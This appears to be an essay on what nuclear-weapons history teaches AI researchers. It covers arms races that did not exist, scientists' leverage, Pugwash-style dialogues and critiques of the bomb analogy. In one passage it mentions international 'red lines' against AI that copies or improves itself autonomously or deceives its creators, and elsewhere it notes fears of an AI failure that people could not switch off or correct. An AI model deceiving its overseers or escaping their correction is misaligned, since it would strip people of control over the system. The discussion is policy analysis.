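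## The debate over what nuclear history teaches AI researchers

Writers who compare AI researchers with the atomic scientists disagree about how much power the atomic scientists had. Posner's opinion essay *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) says they saw the need for limits on the bomb but "felt impotent" to impose them. A later opinion essay, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), draws the opposite lesson, that scientists "possess considerable influence and agency" and are responsible for how they use it. Both descriptions fit the atomic scientists, but at different times. Physicists helped persuade Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously in 1939, but by June 1945 they could not change how Truman used it.

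### Races that did not exist

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the most detailed warning of this kind, *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He argues that American experts twice rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly believed a dictatorship would build it first. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb, though Germany had decided against a large programme by 1942. Daniel Ellsberg, later a famous whistleblower, feared Soviet missiles.

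In the late 1950s, Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, an official study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield finds this sense of urgency and mission very familiar from people who work on AI risk.

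In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The government classified the estimate above top secret.

Belfield argues that the United States would not have rushed to build the atomic bomb or its missiles unless experts had called for it and then done the work. They did so because they believed the country was in a race, and secrecy kept them from learning that it wasn't. He estimates that they brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by about five years. He worries that AI researchers will one day support an emergency American project out of fear of a Chinese one. He wants them to be highly confident that China is racing before they support such a project.

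The step about secrecy is weaker than it looks. Compartmentalisation hid the state of the German programme from most of the project's scientists in 1944, but almost all of them kept working after May 1945, when they all knew that Germany had surrendered. Belfield concedes, in the discussion under his post, that the United States did not slow its missile programme once it learned the truth. Good information about a rival probably matters most before a programme has started. The effects of secrecy also varied. Ord (2022), in a history of the atomic bomb programmes, describes cases where it worked, failed and backfired, and stresses the success of Soviet spies.

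Several readers objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight and had picked two cases that suited him. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival, expecting the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first atomic bomb when it took four years. Belfield accepted that his cases could not show whether overestimating or underestimating rivals is more common. He meant them as cautionary tales, and he thinks the physicists were arguably right to join the project given what they knew at the time.

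The decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is racing, and that joining the race would certainly prevent a defeat but would do some harm in any case by bringing a dangerous technology forward. Joining is worthwhile only if defeat would be more than ten times as bad as that harm. If better intelligence lowered the chance to 1 percent, defeat would have to be more than a hundred times as bad. For refugees from Hitler in 1939, a German monopoly on the bomb would easily have been bad enough to justify joining. AI is a harder case because many people who fear it expect an uncontrolled system to be about equally dangerous whoever builds it. For this reason, the physicist Max Tegmark said that "an AGI race is a suicide race" (AGI is AI with general human-level ability), according to another opinion piece,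 Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*.

Chinese AI is also easier to observe than Soviet missiles were. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, and Belfield suggests tracking large computing centres and watching for top researchers who stop publishing. These methods give only a partial view, since a released model shows what a company could do some time ago. One of his readers added that claims of superiority may be harder to verify for software than for weapons.

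Some races are real, however, such as the open competition among American AI companies. Belfield's threshold for an emergency project was the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income, 0.4 percent, or about $84 billion a year when he wrote. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest about $760 billion in capital this year. Not all of that is for AI, but it is nine times Belfield's figure, and the companies did not need a secret estimate of Chinese strength to spend it. His advice is more useful to governments. In November 2025 an executive order compared the urgency of the American AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 President Trump told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins."

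### Did the scientists give their power away by staying?

Belfield also tells researchers not to give up their power too easily. He argues that the government needed the physicists, so they could have refused to call for the bomb, or left the project once the reason for building it was gone. One reader replied that the physicists had "wielded their power very effectively" but had the wrong goal, because they were mistaken about Germany.

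That reply is convincing for the years up to 1944, when most of the scientists wanted a bomb before Hitler had one and helped to build it. It is less convincing for the summer of 1945, when the signers of Szilard's petition wanted something the government did not and asked for it without threatening to leave. Belfield's other example is the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer and other leading physicists opposed in 1949. They kept taking part in the programme after Truman overruled them. Ellsberg thought the only person who had left because of the hydrogen bomb was his own father, a factory designer, who kept his reason secret.

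It is uncertain whether scientists would have achieved anything by leaving Los Alamos. The Korea Times cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that the laboratory accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the uranium and plutonium plants took 80 percent. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." But cost is a poor measure of leverage, since a small group can stop a large project if nobody else can do its work. Timing was the greater problem, because Los Alamos had a working design by July 1945 and a walkout then would probably have come too late. A walkout in late 1944, when only Rotblat left, might have caused real delay.

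In an earlier paper, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield argued that AI researchers had power because companies relied on their skills and could hardly replace them, so a dispute would do the employer serious harm. Much of his evidence dates from 2018. That April, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The same year, 50 researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott resembled the SDI pledge, but it targeted a university that cared about its standing with other academics, and it worked much faster.

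Belfield expected several things to limit this power. Confidentiality agreements and the lack of unions favoured employers. More graduates might end the talent shortage, though demand could grow just as quickly. Companies could also manage with less skilled staff if they moved from research to routine applications.

Six years later, the shortage of top researchers is much more severe, and confidentiality agreements have become a major grievance. AI companies still worked with the Pentagon after the victory over Maven, and by 2026 Google employees were again asking for limits on military work. Belfield did not discuss the possibility that AI would do the researchers' jobs, but Anthropic now says that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge.

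Most AI researchers who fear the technology have stayed. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic and supported Jacob Coxon after he resigned. Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. There is no reason to doubt him, but employees' willingness to lose money puts pressure on an employer only when they attach it to a demand.

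### Warning before the product exists

Many of these writers believe that the atomic scientists spoke too late and that AI researchers must speak before a dangerous system exists. The Common Dreams opinion piece *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* warns against acting "only in hindsight". The Franck Report's timing supports this view, since work on it started after the government's advisers had recommended using the bomb. Drawing on research about expert groups, Belfield adds that such groups persuade most easily while an issue is new and officials are still working out its technical terms.

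But early warnings about the bomb failed too. The first technical study to find a bomb feasible said that its radioactivity would kill many civilians, which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon". Niels Bohr warned of an arms race a year before the first test. Atomic scientists had far more influence on the public after Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do. Their book *One World or None* became a bestseller in 1946, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*.

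People who warn early usually have little evidence of harm. Belfield noted that opponents of autonomous weapons had no figures on the harm these weapons do, and would have none until somebody deployed them. Campaigners against fallout could cite strontium-90 in children's teeth, but only because nuclear tests had already released it.

Opponents of AI regulation have their own nuclear example, the unfounded fear among some Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion column, reports that these opponents see today's fears about AI as the same sort of exotic worry. Their comparison leaves out how the scientists settled the question. Arthur Compton recalled thinking that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made", and Oppenheimer reviewed the calculations with other scientists before going ahead.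 Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50 percent. His estimate is an informed judgement, but another expert cannot check it the way a physicist can check a calculation.

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had an advantage over AI researchers when they criticised the Sentinel missile defense before the Army had built it, because readers could follow the physics. But AI researchers have more than one chance to be heard, because companies keep releasing new models, and Belfield expected each jump in ability to raise new questions for policymakers. The argument for speaking early is strongest for a system that people could not switch off or correct afterwards.

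### A Pugwash for AI

The Pugwash conferences have inspired proposals for private talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists. Supporters hope such talks would make a later treaty easier to negotiate.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as an effort of this kind. Its participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. They first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines", including that nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, deceive its creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they asked governments to make developers show that their systems will not cross these lines. They also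 proposed funds for safety and verification research, and said these should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Verification could include devices in AI chips that let one country check another's claims about large training runs.

Gardels credits Pugwash with influence on the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. This is generous, because the best evidence concerns the ABM Treaty, and even there it shows mainly that American physicists convinced some Soviet colleagues. The AI scientists seem to have done that already. Pugwash's Soviet members were also powerful at home, and it is unclear whether the Chinese participants have similar access to their leaders. In the United States, any agreement would also have to bind private companies, a problem the physicists of the 1960s did not have.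 And the ABM Treaty came eight years after the conversations of 1964, which is a long time in AI.

Pugwash itself has taken up AI, though mostly as a question about weapons. In July 2025 it helped host a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago, with off-the-record panels. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists AI in nuclear command systems as one topic, along with calls for more human control and more time for decisions. A year later, a larger assembly that included AI industry representatives and AI workers met at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), it ended with a "Rome Declaration" of six principles on AI, nuclear weapons and military competition. A public declaration has more in common with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto than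 with the small private meetings that probably influenced Moscow. Pugwash also reports a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies, which is closer to those private meetings.

Other researchers want an official channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* considers the worry that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, and argues that neither side would bargain over the channel if both felt roughly equally at risk. Private talks between scientists could help create that shared sense of danger, but political leaders may be harder to convince. In the summer of 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", as quoted in the GCSP opinion piece *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), which argues for cooperation.

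### Is the bomb the right comparison?

Some critics reject the nuclear analogy altogether. Mint calls the Manhattan Project and AI development "polar opposites" because the American government started and ran the bomb project and understood what it was building, while private companies started and paid for AI. In a column whose Arabic title means "Artificial intelligence is not the new Manhattan Project", Tooze observes that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of disaster and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their companies.

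The difference in ownership greatly affects who can stop the work, but the nuclear arms race always involved profit too. Tooze himself cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who did their best to keep Washington alarmed. Common Dreams calls many of the supposed differences between the two races "overstated", and it is at least partly right about profit.

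A bomb also has only one use. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a blog post about Richard Rhodes's history of the project, calls it "purely a device of death". AI models write software and forecast the weather, so refusing to build them means giving up benefits as well as avoiding dangers, and a ban on them would be much harder to define than a ban on bombs. In this respect AI is more like inertial guidance, which MIT's engineers supplied for both Polaris missiles and the Apollo spacecraft.

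After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, but experts still dispute whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The Korea Times argues that intelligence alone brings neither unlimited progress nor control, because factories, materials and slow experiments limit what it can achieve, and cites Los Alamos's small share of the Manhattan Project's cost as an example. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a clever machine could do anything, but an AI system would not need unlimited power to do enormous harm.

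These objections weaken 1945 as a precedent more than they weaken the later disputes over missile defense. Sentinel and SDI were unproven systems, distinguished experts disagreed about them in public, and companies expected to profit. Belfield used the experts behind the ABM Treaty as a model for AI researchers, but noted doubts about whether those concerned with military AI were united enough to play the same role.

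David Parnas argued that nobody could trust SDI's software without realistic tests, and his argument applies quite directly to AI. AI companies can reply that they correct their models as errors turn up in everyday use. That is a good answer for ordinary faults, but not for a failure too serious to correct afterwards, which is the kind Coxon and Hubinger fear.

Missile defense is still an imperfect precedent for AI. Its critics argued that the system would fail, and they needed only to show that a cheap decoy could fool it. Many critics of AI fear that it will become too capable, and the advances that worry them also give customers and investors a reason to want more of it.
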